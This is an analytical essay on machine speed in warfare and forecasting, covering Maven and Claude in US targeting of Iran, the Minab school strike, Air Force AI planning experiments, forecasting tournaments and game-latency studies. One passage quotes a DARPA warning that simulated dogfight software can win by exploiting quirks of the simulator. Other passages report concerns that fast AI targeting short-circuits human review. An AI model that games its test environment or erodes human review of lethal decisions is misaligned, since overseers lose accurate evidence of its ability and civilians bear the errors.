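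The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, estimates how long new battlefield technology stayed in service in Ukraine before something replaced it:

| Period | Time in service |
|---|---|
| 2022 | About 7 months |
| 2023 | 5–6 months |
| 2024 | 3–4 months |
| Early 2025 | 4–6 weeks |

An army may switch to a better drone while the old one still works, so these times are only a rough guide to how quickly the enemy found a counter.

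Some changes are also much harder to counter than others. Small attack drones known as FPVs, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera, usually depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. If a drone switches to a new radio frequency, the enemy can retune its jammers. Russia was the first to use FPVs that trail a fiber-optic cable instead of using radio, according to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025). The Lowy Institute calls these drones impossible to jam and harder to detect.

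Short service lives make fast production more valuable. Suppose an army equips its units with a new device at a steady pace until an enemy countermeasure makes it useless. The table shows the army's benefit as a share of what it would have gained if every unit had had the device from the first day.

| Time to equip every unit | Device works for 30 weeks | Device works for 5 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 80% | 21% |
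| 4 weeks | 93% | 60% |

Tripling the pace of production raises the benefit of a long-lived device by about a sixth but nearly triples the benefit of a short-lived one. Paperwork can cancel these gains. Lyuba Shipovich, head of Dignitas Ukraine, a nonprofit that helps the army with technology, told The Strategist that a mobile drone repair workshop took nine months to certify. Even in 2022, new technology lasted less than nine months.

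Shipovich credits Ukraine's success to its decentralized approach. Bob Tollast, a researcher at the British defense institute RUSI, agrees that small, semi-autonomous teams worked very well while Russia had no advanced drone operation of its own. But in RUSI's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine's drone warriors* (2025), Tollast says Russia has since worked hard to learn from Ukraine's experience. Its highly organized Rubikon unit now hunts Ukrainian drone crews, and Tollast thinks Ukraine needs a clear, centralized battle plan in response. Israel's army faced a similar problem after its brigades fought too independently in 1956. When one team discovers a new tactic, it does little to help the others if it takes three months to reach them and the enemy counters it in five weeks.

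Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) credit Ukraine's drones with helping to halt the largest land invasion in Europe since 1945. That is a success for a defender, but the war still entered its fifth year in 2026. Both sides adapted quickly and may have canceled out each other's gains, since the advantage comes from adapting faster than the opponent. Tollast offers another explanation: drones favor the defender because they make the battlefield transparent. In that case, an attacker could adapt somewhat faster than the defender and still be stuck. The stalemate fits both explanations, and neither implies that Ukraine could safely have adapted more slowly.

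### What Maven speeds up

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, shortens the staff work between detecting a target and attacking it. According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and social media into one picture. Staff then use the same program to nominate targets, find weapons that can reach them, send out the orders and assess the damage. This work used to take hundreds of people hours or days, and now takes minutes.

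*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that Claude, Anthropic's language model, scans and summarizes documents for the system. According to DefenseScoop, Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told reporters that AI tools can turn hours and sometimes days of work into seconds, but that humans will always decide what to shoot.

This speed matters most against targets that move. If a missile launcher will drive away in two hours and the flight to reach it takes one, cutting staff work from six hours to ten minutes makes the strike possible. Against buildings, the time saved lets the staff attack more of them per day but doesn't make any strike more accurate.

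Faster processing also doesn't help if the system misidentifies objects. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and under 30% in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has probably improved since then, but opponents can make targets harder to identify. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian interviewed for the same article, said automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

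### Plans written by staff and by software

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, that compared military staff against AI tools at writing "courses of action". These are outline plans for decisions such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a set of targets.

| Experiment | Staff | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Error rate similar to AI | About 7 times faster |
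| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, not all workable |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

Officials described the second experiment in different ways. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* said the software was about as accurate as people. Days later, Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that he described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. These descriptions could both be accurate if the human staff also made mistakes. The developers had only two weeks to build the tools, and the Air Force said that one adjustment would have raised a tool's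 share of valid plans from 70% to over 90%.

Subtle errors matter because someone has to find them. A commander needs only one good plan, so an officer can check plans one at a time and stop at the first that passes. If 70% of plans are valid and each check takes two minutes, this takes about three minutes on average. Checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three. But if the officer misses half of the bad plans, about 18% of the plans that pass will be bad. If 97% of plans are valid, that falls to 1.5%.

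The 97% in the third experiment comes with many qualifications. It came from the best tool, whose developers had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated all the text in the briefing beforehand. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, told Breaking Defense that the Air Force had deliberately taken the human participants out of their comfort zone. According to *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), they had an hour to solve problems that included protecting a drifting Navy vessel, after reading about 20 pages of new material. Most had trained for air operations, and one had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Henley (2026) adds in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation could not fully include weather, so people announced events such as airfield closures manually.

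The experiment is good evidence that software can absorb unfamiliar information under time pressure better than people can. It is much weaker evidence about foresight, since a plan can be viable and still be the one the enemy expects. Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning process. If each step took 19 minutes, cutting this one to a minute would shorten the process by about 7%.

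The Air Force held a larger experiment in May 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund on a "significant acceleration" in decisions, though the analysis was still under way. In a later experiment, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that this experiment also measured the operators' workload. Neither article gives error rates to compare with those of 2025.

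### Operation Epic Fury

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The stated aim of the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, was to dismantle "the Iranian regime's security apparatus", starting with places that posed an imminent threat, according to U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

American officials published running totals of targets struck. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Weapons of 'Epic Fury'* gives over 1,000 for the first day, and Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* gives over 5,000 for the first ten. The fact sheet lists about 6,000 after 13 days. The White House counted over 13,000 after 38 days, as reported in Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Subtracting each total from the next gives rough daily rates:

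| Period | Targets struck | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–10 | 4,000 | 440 |
| Days 11–13 | 1,000 | 330 |
| Days 14–38 | 7,000 | 280 |

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize the first day's targets, at more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion. That day was the fastest, but it also had the most preparation behind it. Albergotti reports that Central Command maintains a list of targets in Iran that the United States has compiled over decades. It is not public how many of the first thousand targets were new suggestions from software.

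Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book's claim that Maven has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day. That is about fifteen times the average number American forces struck per day in Iran, so finding targets would no longer limit a campaign like this one.

Iran fired back within hours, at Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Kuwait, and hit the US Fifth Fleet's base in Bahrain. American cyber and electronic attacks had probably disrupted Iranian command badly, but Forces News thinks missile commanders relied on orders written before the war. In Boyd's theory, a side that can't keep up with events loses the ability to act together, but Iranian crews that already had orders could fire without keeping up. The Americans had evidently expected missile attacks, since their forces included Patriot and THAAD interceptors.

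It is harder to say whether they foresaw what the strikes would achieve. The targets included more than 2,000 command posts and similar sites. Yet in September, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Korea Times, still described the conflict as ongoing. The UN experts warned that the Iranian government might soon execute more than 70 people, so at least its courts and prisons had survived. The number of targets struck is a poor measure of progress towards a political aim, just as Germany met its forecast for Soviet divisions destroyed in 1941 and still lost the campaign. However, Iran might have fired many more missiles if the strikes had been slower.

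### The school in Minab

On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Iranian state media said it killed 168 people, most of them children. The Associated Press found that at least one American missile hit the school. Early US military reviews also indicated American responsibility, according to CNN reporting carried by KEYT in July. The UN experts concluded that the school building, not the compound, was the intended point of impact. By mid-September the US government had not directly accepted responsibility or released its investigation's findings.

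The reason the building was targeted is less certain. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that the investigation would probably blame old information. The Decoder, drawing on later reporting, describes flaws in the military's target databases and a missed note that identified the building as a school.

AI's role in the strike remains disputed. Critics have blamed the military's reliance on it, while Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame human analysts. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have turned up the school. Albergotti argues that AI would probably have noticed these signs. Even if it would have, that doesn't establish what the software used that day did with the target.

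If outdated information was the cause, the strike had a very long latency, because it relied on an observation made before the building became a separate school. If that observation was five years old, cutting the staff work from two days to ten minutes would have shortened the latency by about 0.1 percent, far less than a new observation of the building would have.

The Pentagon could have rechecked its targets and still run a fast campaign. If each check took half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which about 63 people could complete in one eight-hour shift. But the number of reviewers has to grow with the number of targets, and ProPublica reports that the Pentagon instead dissolved its civilian protection mission in the year before the war. Current and former staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian deaths.

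Video pointing to an American missile surfaced within days. At the average rates above, American forces would have struck about 1,900 targets by the end of the third day. Those could have included other targets with the same kind of error in their records.

### Two views of machine speed

The case for speed is strongest where delay lets the enemy shoot. If an attacker destroys a launcher on the first day, it can't fire on the second, and the attacker doesn't need to predict where it would have moved. Hvylya, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven and Claude turned weeks of planning into "real-time operations" and reduced Iran's ability to strike back. The Australian Army Research Centre draws a similar lesson from Ukraine, arguing that countries willing to speed up their innovation cycles are best placed to keep an edge. This is good advice for a country that has fallen behind, but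 the edge disappears if its rivals all follow it too.

Kane and Chaudhry support wider use of AI but think testing has fallen too far behind. A Pentagon strategy from January 2026 requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable systems but did not name an office to check them or fund the work. Kane and Chaudhry expect operators to defer too readily to fluent recommendations that come with exact coordinates. They also warn that operators who don't know how a model fails may stop trusting it and work around it, so rushed testing could slow adoption.

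The usual safeguard is to have a person approve each strike. Witnesses told Congress in September that this may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, told Albergotti that there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

Speed can also make a war harder to stop. Attacks that cut off an enemy's headquarters may delay its decisions, but they can also prevent its units from receiving an order to cease fire. If those units already have orders to attack neighboring countries, the war may spread before either government decides to widen it.

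In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue more generally that AI makes good data and judgment more valuable. They treat AI as a way to make prediction cheaper, where prediction includes filling in missing information, such as what a building is used for. As prediction gets cheaper, people use more of it, but a decision also needs data and judgment. By judgment they mean deciding which outcomes matter and how much.

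A simple targeting decision illustrates the point. Count the benefit of destroying a real command post as 1 and the harm of hitting a school as *c*. If *p* is the probability that the building is a command post, the attack is worthwhile only if

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

The attacker must be more than 50% sure if *c* is 1, and more than 99% sure if *c* is 100. Software can improve the estimate of *p*, but better sensors can't determine the right value of *c*.

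Goldfarb and Lindsay think automation works best when the data are good and the judgment is clear. They warn of "premature automation" when the judgment is clear but the data are poor. The rule that applied in Minab was clear, since military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. By most accounts the data were the problem. Whether this was premature automation depends on what the software did, which is still unresolved.

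The division between prediction and judgment has become harder to maintain. Maven reportedly ranks targets by strategic importance, which requires criteria for what matters in the war. Either people specified those criteria or the system inferred them from its data and instructions. If nobody examines the ranking, people are leaving part of the judgment to the software.

Goldfarb and Lindsay also expected enemies to attack the data and judgment that AI depends on, which could make wars longer and more confusing. In Ukraine, camouflage is a cheap way to mount such an attack, and the war has been long. But the front might have stalled even without AI, because cheap human-piloted drones already make it dangerous to move in the open.

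## 1980s to 2026: how much foresight extra machine thinking buys

The software that American forces used in Iran cut staff work from days to minutes. A side with fast machines could also use the time it saves to look further ahead, so speed might produce foresight. How much foresight it produces depends partly on the kind of speed.

*Serial speed* is the number of consecutive steps a machine can take per hour. Suppose a machine needs ten hours for a plan that takes 600 steps of reasoning, each dependent on the one before. A machine with twice the serial speed finishes in five hours, but a thousand copies of the original still need ten because they can't work on different steps at the same time. In many problems, only some of the work has to happen in order. If that share is a tenth, a thousand copies can finish in about a tenth of the time one machine would need. Better knowledge also helps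 by making steps unnecessary, as when a chess master recognizes a position and doesn't have to work it out.

### Search depth

A chess player has about 35 legal moves on average. A program that examines *b* moves at every turn, and looks *d* moves ahead (counting each side's moves separately), has to examine about *b*ᵈ positions. If its computer becomes *k* times faster, it can examine *k* times as many positions in the same time, so it can look

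ln *k* / ln *b*

moves further ahead. Programs rarely need to examine all 35 moves. The classic method, alpha-beta pruning, drops a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. At best, this cuts *b* to about the square root of 35, or roughly 6.

| Speed-up | Extra moves if *b* = 35 | If *b* = 6 | If *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 19.9 |

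With *b* at 6, a thousandfold speed-up adds 3.9 moves of foresight, or about two for each side. Modern programs are much better at picking out moves to ignore, which brings *b* closer to 2. With *b* at 2, the same speed-up would add ten moves. A general or a minister has many more options than a chess player, and their opponents don't wait while they think. If 1,000 options were worth examining at every step, a thousandfold speed-up would add only one step.

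Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, measured the value of extra depth around 1980 by having versions of his chess machine Belle play each other. Looking five moves ahead instead of four raised its rating by about 335 points, but looking nine ahead instead of eight raised it by only about 120. If each extra move took six times as long, doubling the thinking time was worth about 130 points at the shallow end and 46 at the deep end. (A player with a 50-point lead scores about 57% against the other.)

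These figures are dated, since Belle was much weaker than a chess program on a phone today. Matches between versions of one program also tend to exaggerate the value of depth, because the deeper version searches nearly everything its opponent does and a little more. But the gains kept shrinking as programs improved. When testers matched engines against themselves in the 2010s, doubling the thinking time typically added over 100 rating points in games lasting seconds and closer to 50 in slower ones. Today's best engines draw almost every slow game from the normal starting position, so giving one of them twice as much time barely changes the score.

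*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares such gains with what a side would gain by just trying again. Suppose each side submits its best attempt at a task, and every attempt is independent and equally likely to be the best. If one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one, the first wins ten times out of eleven, which is equivalent to a 400-point Elo lead. Retrying therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in computing, or 120 per doubling, which is more than chess engines gain at long time controls. But a chess player can't replay a game and keep the best result. Retrying works only if someone can tell which attempt is best, and nobody can do that reliably for a war plan before the war.

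Training can replace thinking during play. Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) studied programs that play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. On a nine-by-nine board, a program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth of the computing during play to reach the same strength. At that rate, about 350 times as much training would make up for a thousandfold disadvantage in speed. This substitution reaches its limit when the program plays on trained judgment alone, without looking ahead. Prussian railway planning similarly replaced later thinking with preparation, but a Hex program can practice on real games of Hex, as many as its owners can pay for.

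### The limit from chaos

A chess program knows exactly what position each move leads to. A weather forecaster starts from imperfect measurements, and the errors grow. If an error starts at δ₀ and grows exponentially at a rate *λ*, it reaches the largest tolerable size, Δ, after

*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(Δ/δ₀).

If errors double every two days, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by about 20 days, because a thousand is about ten doublings. A faster computer produces the same forecast sooner but doesn't extend it.

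Edward Lorenz, the American meteorologist whose work made chaos famous, argued in 1969 that better measurement can't extend weather forecasts indefinitely, although the formula implies that it can. Palmer (2024) explains the argument in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Errors in forecasting large storm systems double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside them double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds faster still. The small errors spread to larger scales until they spoil the forecast of the storm. Suppose a model predicts storms seven days ahead. Halving the spacing of its grid leaves errors on a finer scale, where they grow twice as fast, so the forecast gains only three and a half days. Each further halving adds half as much as the one before, so the total never exceeds 14 days.

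Halving a weather model's grid spacing takes about eight times as much computing, because the grid has four times as many columns and the model must take twice as many time steps. In Palmer's example, a computer 512 times faster would extend the forecast from 7 days to about 13, and no further increase in speed could add another full day.

Lorenz's argument isn't conclusive. The main objection, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that his model used equations for two-dimensional flow. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggest that errors in the large-scale weather pattern may often limit forecasts of smaller weather systems more than the tiniest motions do. If so, better measurements would still help. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the finite limit follows rigorously from the equations of fluid motion.

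In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used the AI weather model GraphCast to test how far ahead the weather can be predicted. They ran it from 732 starting times in 2020, compared the forecasts with the weather that followed, then repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average. In a smaller set with a longer adjustment period, forecasts of the main pressure pattern stayed useful for 27.5 days.

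Vonich and Hakim showed that the model can follow the real weather for about a month from certain starting states, and they present this as a challenge to the two-week limit. But they found those states by using the later weather, which no forecaster has, and they acknowledge that finding such states in real time remains an open problem. Lorenz's argument was about starting states that are slightly wrong, so it is compatible with a good forecast from exactly the right one.

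Some of the improvement also came from canceling GraphCast's mistakes. The adjusted starting states reduced the error of a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, found that they could reduce the error about as much by adjusting the model instead of the starting state. They then accepted changes to the starting state only if these also helped Pangu-Weather. That narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, so the remaining changes are more likely to be corrections to the measured weather.

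Current AI weather models may also be unsuitable for testing Lorenz's limit. If researchers shrink the starting error a thousandfold, it grows explosively at first in a physics-based model but not in Pangu-Weather. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace this to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motion. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances a day at a time was skillful for 9.3 days, while the version that advances an hour at a time was skillful for only 2.0, even though its error growth was closer to that of a physics-based model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the coarser models learn how small motions affect large ones without inheriting the rapid growth of small errors.

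Forecasts can reach further ahead when the question is broader. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that forecast skill drops quickly for the first 10 to 15 days and slowly after that. Forecasts of daily rain and wind beat the historical average for about 30 to 40 days, and forecasts of a week's average wind do so for 50 to 60. But more training can't extend a horizon indefinitely. In a simplified atmosphere, *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) found that ten-day forecasts of individual variables kept improving with more training data, while 15-day forecasts had almost no skill regardless of the amount.

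### Are machine forecasts of human affairs poor?

Nobody has measured how fast errors grow in politics or war, so the evidence on human affairs comes mostly from forecasting tournaments. The online platform Metaculus compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots, which can't see the professionals' forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score against the professionals, where 0 is a tie:

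| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the last two tournaments could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already reported the same result for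 one system, though it described ForecastBench as relatively easy.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would do on today's questions. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute accepts that the estimate grows less reliable with time. Dominus (2026) raises a more damaging objection in *The Copier Line*. On questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench shows participants the market price, and none of its 527 forecasters reliably beat that price, so a system can come close to the superforecasters by nearly copying it. This objection doesn't apply to ForecastBench's other questions, which come from statistical series, or to the Metaculus tournaments, where the bots had to match people whose forecasts they couldn't see.

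We can therefore no longer safely assume that machines predict badly, at least on well-defined questions that resolve within a few months. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thought the best language models were close to competing with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, though he had written a year earlier that they couldn't. In August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these agents.

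*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared language models with prediction markets. Some models beat the market at longer horizons, but the market took in breaking news faster and was more accurate in the last hours before an event. These results are for 2025 models, and how often a model receives news depends on its operators.

Most tournament questions are about what will happen, whereas a commander wants to know what the enemy will do *if* the army attacks. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier. Experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters on them. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. Armies tend to attack when the enemy already looks weak, so a collapse after an attack may have had other causes. The institute is studying this problem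 with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same saved position with one decision changed.

Human and machine forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, and it did. One miss proves little, but Alexander describes a pattern of misses over several years. A side that trusts these forecasters on ordinary politics should be more careful when its opponent's technology is changing quickly.

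### When thinking longer stops helping

Suppose a forecast's squared error has two parts. Facts the forecaster hasn't observed contribute 4. Hasty analysis initially contributes another 4, but this part shrinks in inverse proportion to the thinking done. A tenfold speed-up cuts the total from 8 to 4.4, and a further hundredfold speed-up cuts it only to 4.004. A new observation that halved the first part would reduce the error by 2, about five times as much as the hundredfold speed-up. In 1941, the German staff lacked facts they needed to count Soviet reserves correctly, and longer study of the same reports might not have corrected their count.

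Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, tested something similar. They had AI agents forecast 330 real events from early 2026 while news articles arrived day by day. The agents had to name the outcome themselves instead of choosing from a list. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was right about 25% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but comparisons within the experiment remain useful:

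| What GPT-5.5 could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Search only the news available at the start | 17.9% |
| Search each day's news and update its forecasts | 24.8% |
| Search all the news and answer each question afresh, a day before the event | 31.2% |

Raising the model's reasoning effort helped at first, partly because the model searched much more at the "high" setting than at lower ones. The highest setting brought no further gain. When Goel and colleagues replaced the full search with a single query, accuracy fell by half. Much of the benefit of higher effort therefore seems to come from looking things up.

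The gap between 24.8% and 31.2% has a different cause. Day-by-day agents had nearly the same news by the end, but they had their own earlier forecasts too and may have held on to them too long. In another test, Goel and colleagues started several agents with the weakest agent's forecasts. None recovered enough to score better than making no forecast, even though they were told their forecasts were scoring badly. These agents adapted slowly even though they could update every day, much like the learner in the Top and Bottom game whose old results outweighed the new ones.

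In other tests, too, longer reasoning eventually stopped helping. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that GPT-5 scored about 52% on a set of factual questions even when it used ten times as many tokens, the small pieces of text in which a model reasons. A model that never learned a fact usually can't deduce it. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then steadily declined as reasoning grew longer. The test pushed models to continue after they would have stopped, so the decline doesn't show that a model trained to reason for longer would do worse.

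Parallel copies reach a limit too. If each forecast has an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the average of *n* forecasts has a variance of

*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*.

With a correlation *ρ* of 0.5, ten forecasts reduce the variance to 0.55, and a thousand reduce it only to about 0.50. Copies of one model given the same news are probably more correlated than that. In the spring tournament, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored around −2, according to Metaculus. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

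## 2020 to 2026: machine reaction speed tested in dogfights and live games

In most contests, unlike in chess, the situation changes while a machine computes its next move, so a carefully chosen move can come too late to be useful. Since 2020, researchers have measured the effect of this delay in simulated dogfights and in video games that keep running while the software computes.

### Five dogfights in a simulator

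In August 2020 DARPA, a US military research agency, held the finals of its AlphaDogfight Trials, for which eight companies had written software to fly a simulated F-16 fighter. The winning program, by Heron Systems, then fought a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, Banger had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and had recently graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. The software won 5–0. *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (Pressman, 2020) reports that it won all five rounds in under two minutes.

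The score doesn't show how much of the software's advantage came from speed, aim or information, so the event is an imperfect test of John Boyd's theory, even though he built it on dogfights. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commented on the event for DARPA, called the software's aim "superhuman" (Aviation Today, 2020). The software also had exact information about both aircraft at every moment, so it had almost no observing to do. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) notes that the simulator could give Banger only part of this information.

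The simulator may have helped the AI in another way. The Next Web (2020) quotes a DARPA official's warning that simulation is "doomed to succeed", since a program can win by exploiting a quirk of the simulated world. Mock concluded in C4ISRNET that the AI worked "in this specific scenario".

According to DefenceTalk, DARPA's next step was to test such software in real aircraft and measure how far pilots trusted it. In April 2024 the agency announced that AI had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots were on board but did not have to take over. The engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. DARPA did not say who won, so the flights are good evidence that software can dogfight safely in the air, but they don't show whether it does so better than a pilot.

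### Trading accuracy for speed

Language models are much slower than flight software. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had them play the fighting game *Street Fighter*. The model reads a short description of the fight and picks a move. To make it faster, the researchers stored some of its internal numbers in 4 bits instead of 8, which speeds up the arithmetic but makes it less precise. The opponent was always the same model at 16 bits, with a latency of 349 milliseconds.

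| Share of layers cut to 4 bits | Latency (milliseconds) | Matches won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 222 | 72.5% |
| 20% | 207 | 77.5% |
| 30% | 200 | 80% |
| 40% | 192 | 62.5% |
| 60% | 178 | 12.5% |
| 80% | 153 | 0% |

The top row is the best evidence that speed helps. An 8-bit model plays almost as well as a 16-bit one, so it probably won most of its matches because it acted sooner. If each figure comes from 40 matches, as the percentages suggest, the further rise to 80% amounts to three extra wins and could easily be luck, but the collapse further down the table is too large to be luck. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so a latency under 200 milliseconds brought no benefit to offset the growing number of mistakes.

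Kang and colleagues also built a simulated stock exchange that gave faster traders better prices. A model with 14 billion parameters and a latency of 713 milliseconds gained 26.5% in a day, while one with half as many parameters and a latency of 386 milliseconds lost 7.3%. The test used two stocks on August 5, 2024, an unusually volatile day, so the percentages would not carry over to an ordinary week. The smaller model likely lost money despite its speed because a better price does little to help a trader who has misread the market.

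### Planning while the game runs

*Street Fighter* leaves little room for planning. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses three games in which a tempting move can lead to trouble later. In *Freeway*, the player crosses lanes of traffic. In *Snake*, the player steers a growing snake to collect apples without hitting anything. In *Overcooked*, the player makes soup with a partner that follows a script. The game advances one step each time the model has generated a set number of tokens. If no move is ready, the game applies a default, such as carrying straight on.

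Wen and colleagues compared three designs:

- The *reactive* agent gives a brief answer at every step.
- The *planning* agent reasons at length, over several steps if necessary, and then issues a series of moves.
- The *combined* agent, AgileThinker, runs both kinds of model at once. The planner keeps working on an old snapshot of the game, while the fast model chooses each move using the latest observation and whatever the planner has written so far.

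With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent's average score fell from 0.89 on easy versions of the games to 0.15 on hard ones, where 1 is the best result any agent achieved. The combined agent fell from 0.88 to 0.50. Wen and colleagues then kept the difficulty at medium and changed the time allowed:

| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
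| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

In one game of *Snake*, the reactive agent went for the nearest apple and reached a dead end three moves later. Reacting faster would not have helped, because its move towards the apple could not be undone. The planner noticed the trap, but its snake hit a wall while it was still reasoning about a position two steps old. The combined agent's fast model read the planner's unfinished warning and turned towards a safer apple.

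The combined agent benefits from running two models at once. When Wen and colleagues made the models share the same computing capacity, its average fell only from 0.77 to 0.72, so extra computing explains little of its lead.

This test also separates a machine's speed from its judgment. If the game ran at a fixed pace and new hardware generated tokens eight times as fast, the planning agent would move from the bottom row of the table to the top. Its score would rise from 0.05 to 0.92 with no improvement in its reasoning. Wen and colleagues checked their results against a real clock, but at the speed of the service they used, 8,000 tokens took about six minutes. The snake moved only one square in that time, and the planning agent still scored 0.04.

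### A slow teacher for a fast player

Many tests of game-playing models hide this problem. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), for example, covers twelve commercial games, including a version of *Street Fighter*, but advances each game only after the model has answered. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much difference the pause makes by running six games, including *Mario*, *Snake* and *Tetris*, both paused and live. In the live games, the last command stays in force until the next one arrives.

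They compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, with Jev, a *decision model* that scores a list of permitted actions instead of writing out its reasoning. Scores run from 0 to 100, and these are averages over the six games:

| Model | Average latency | Paused | Live | Live at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 19 seconds | 43.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Jev | 0.5 seconds | 28.3 | 13.5 | 6.6 |

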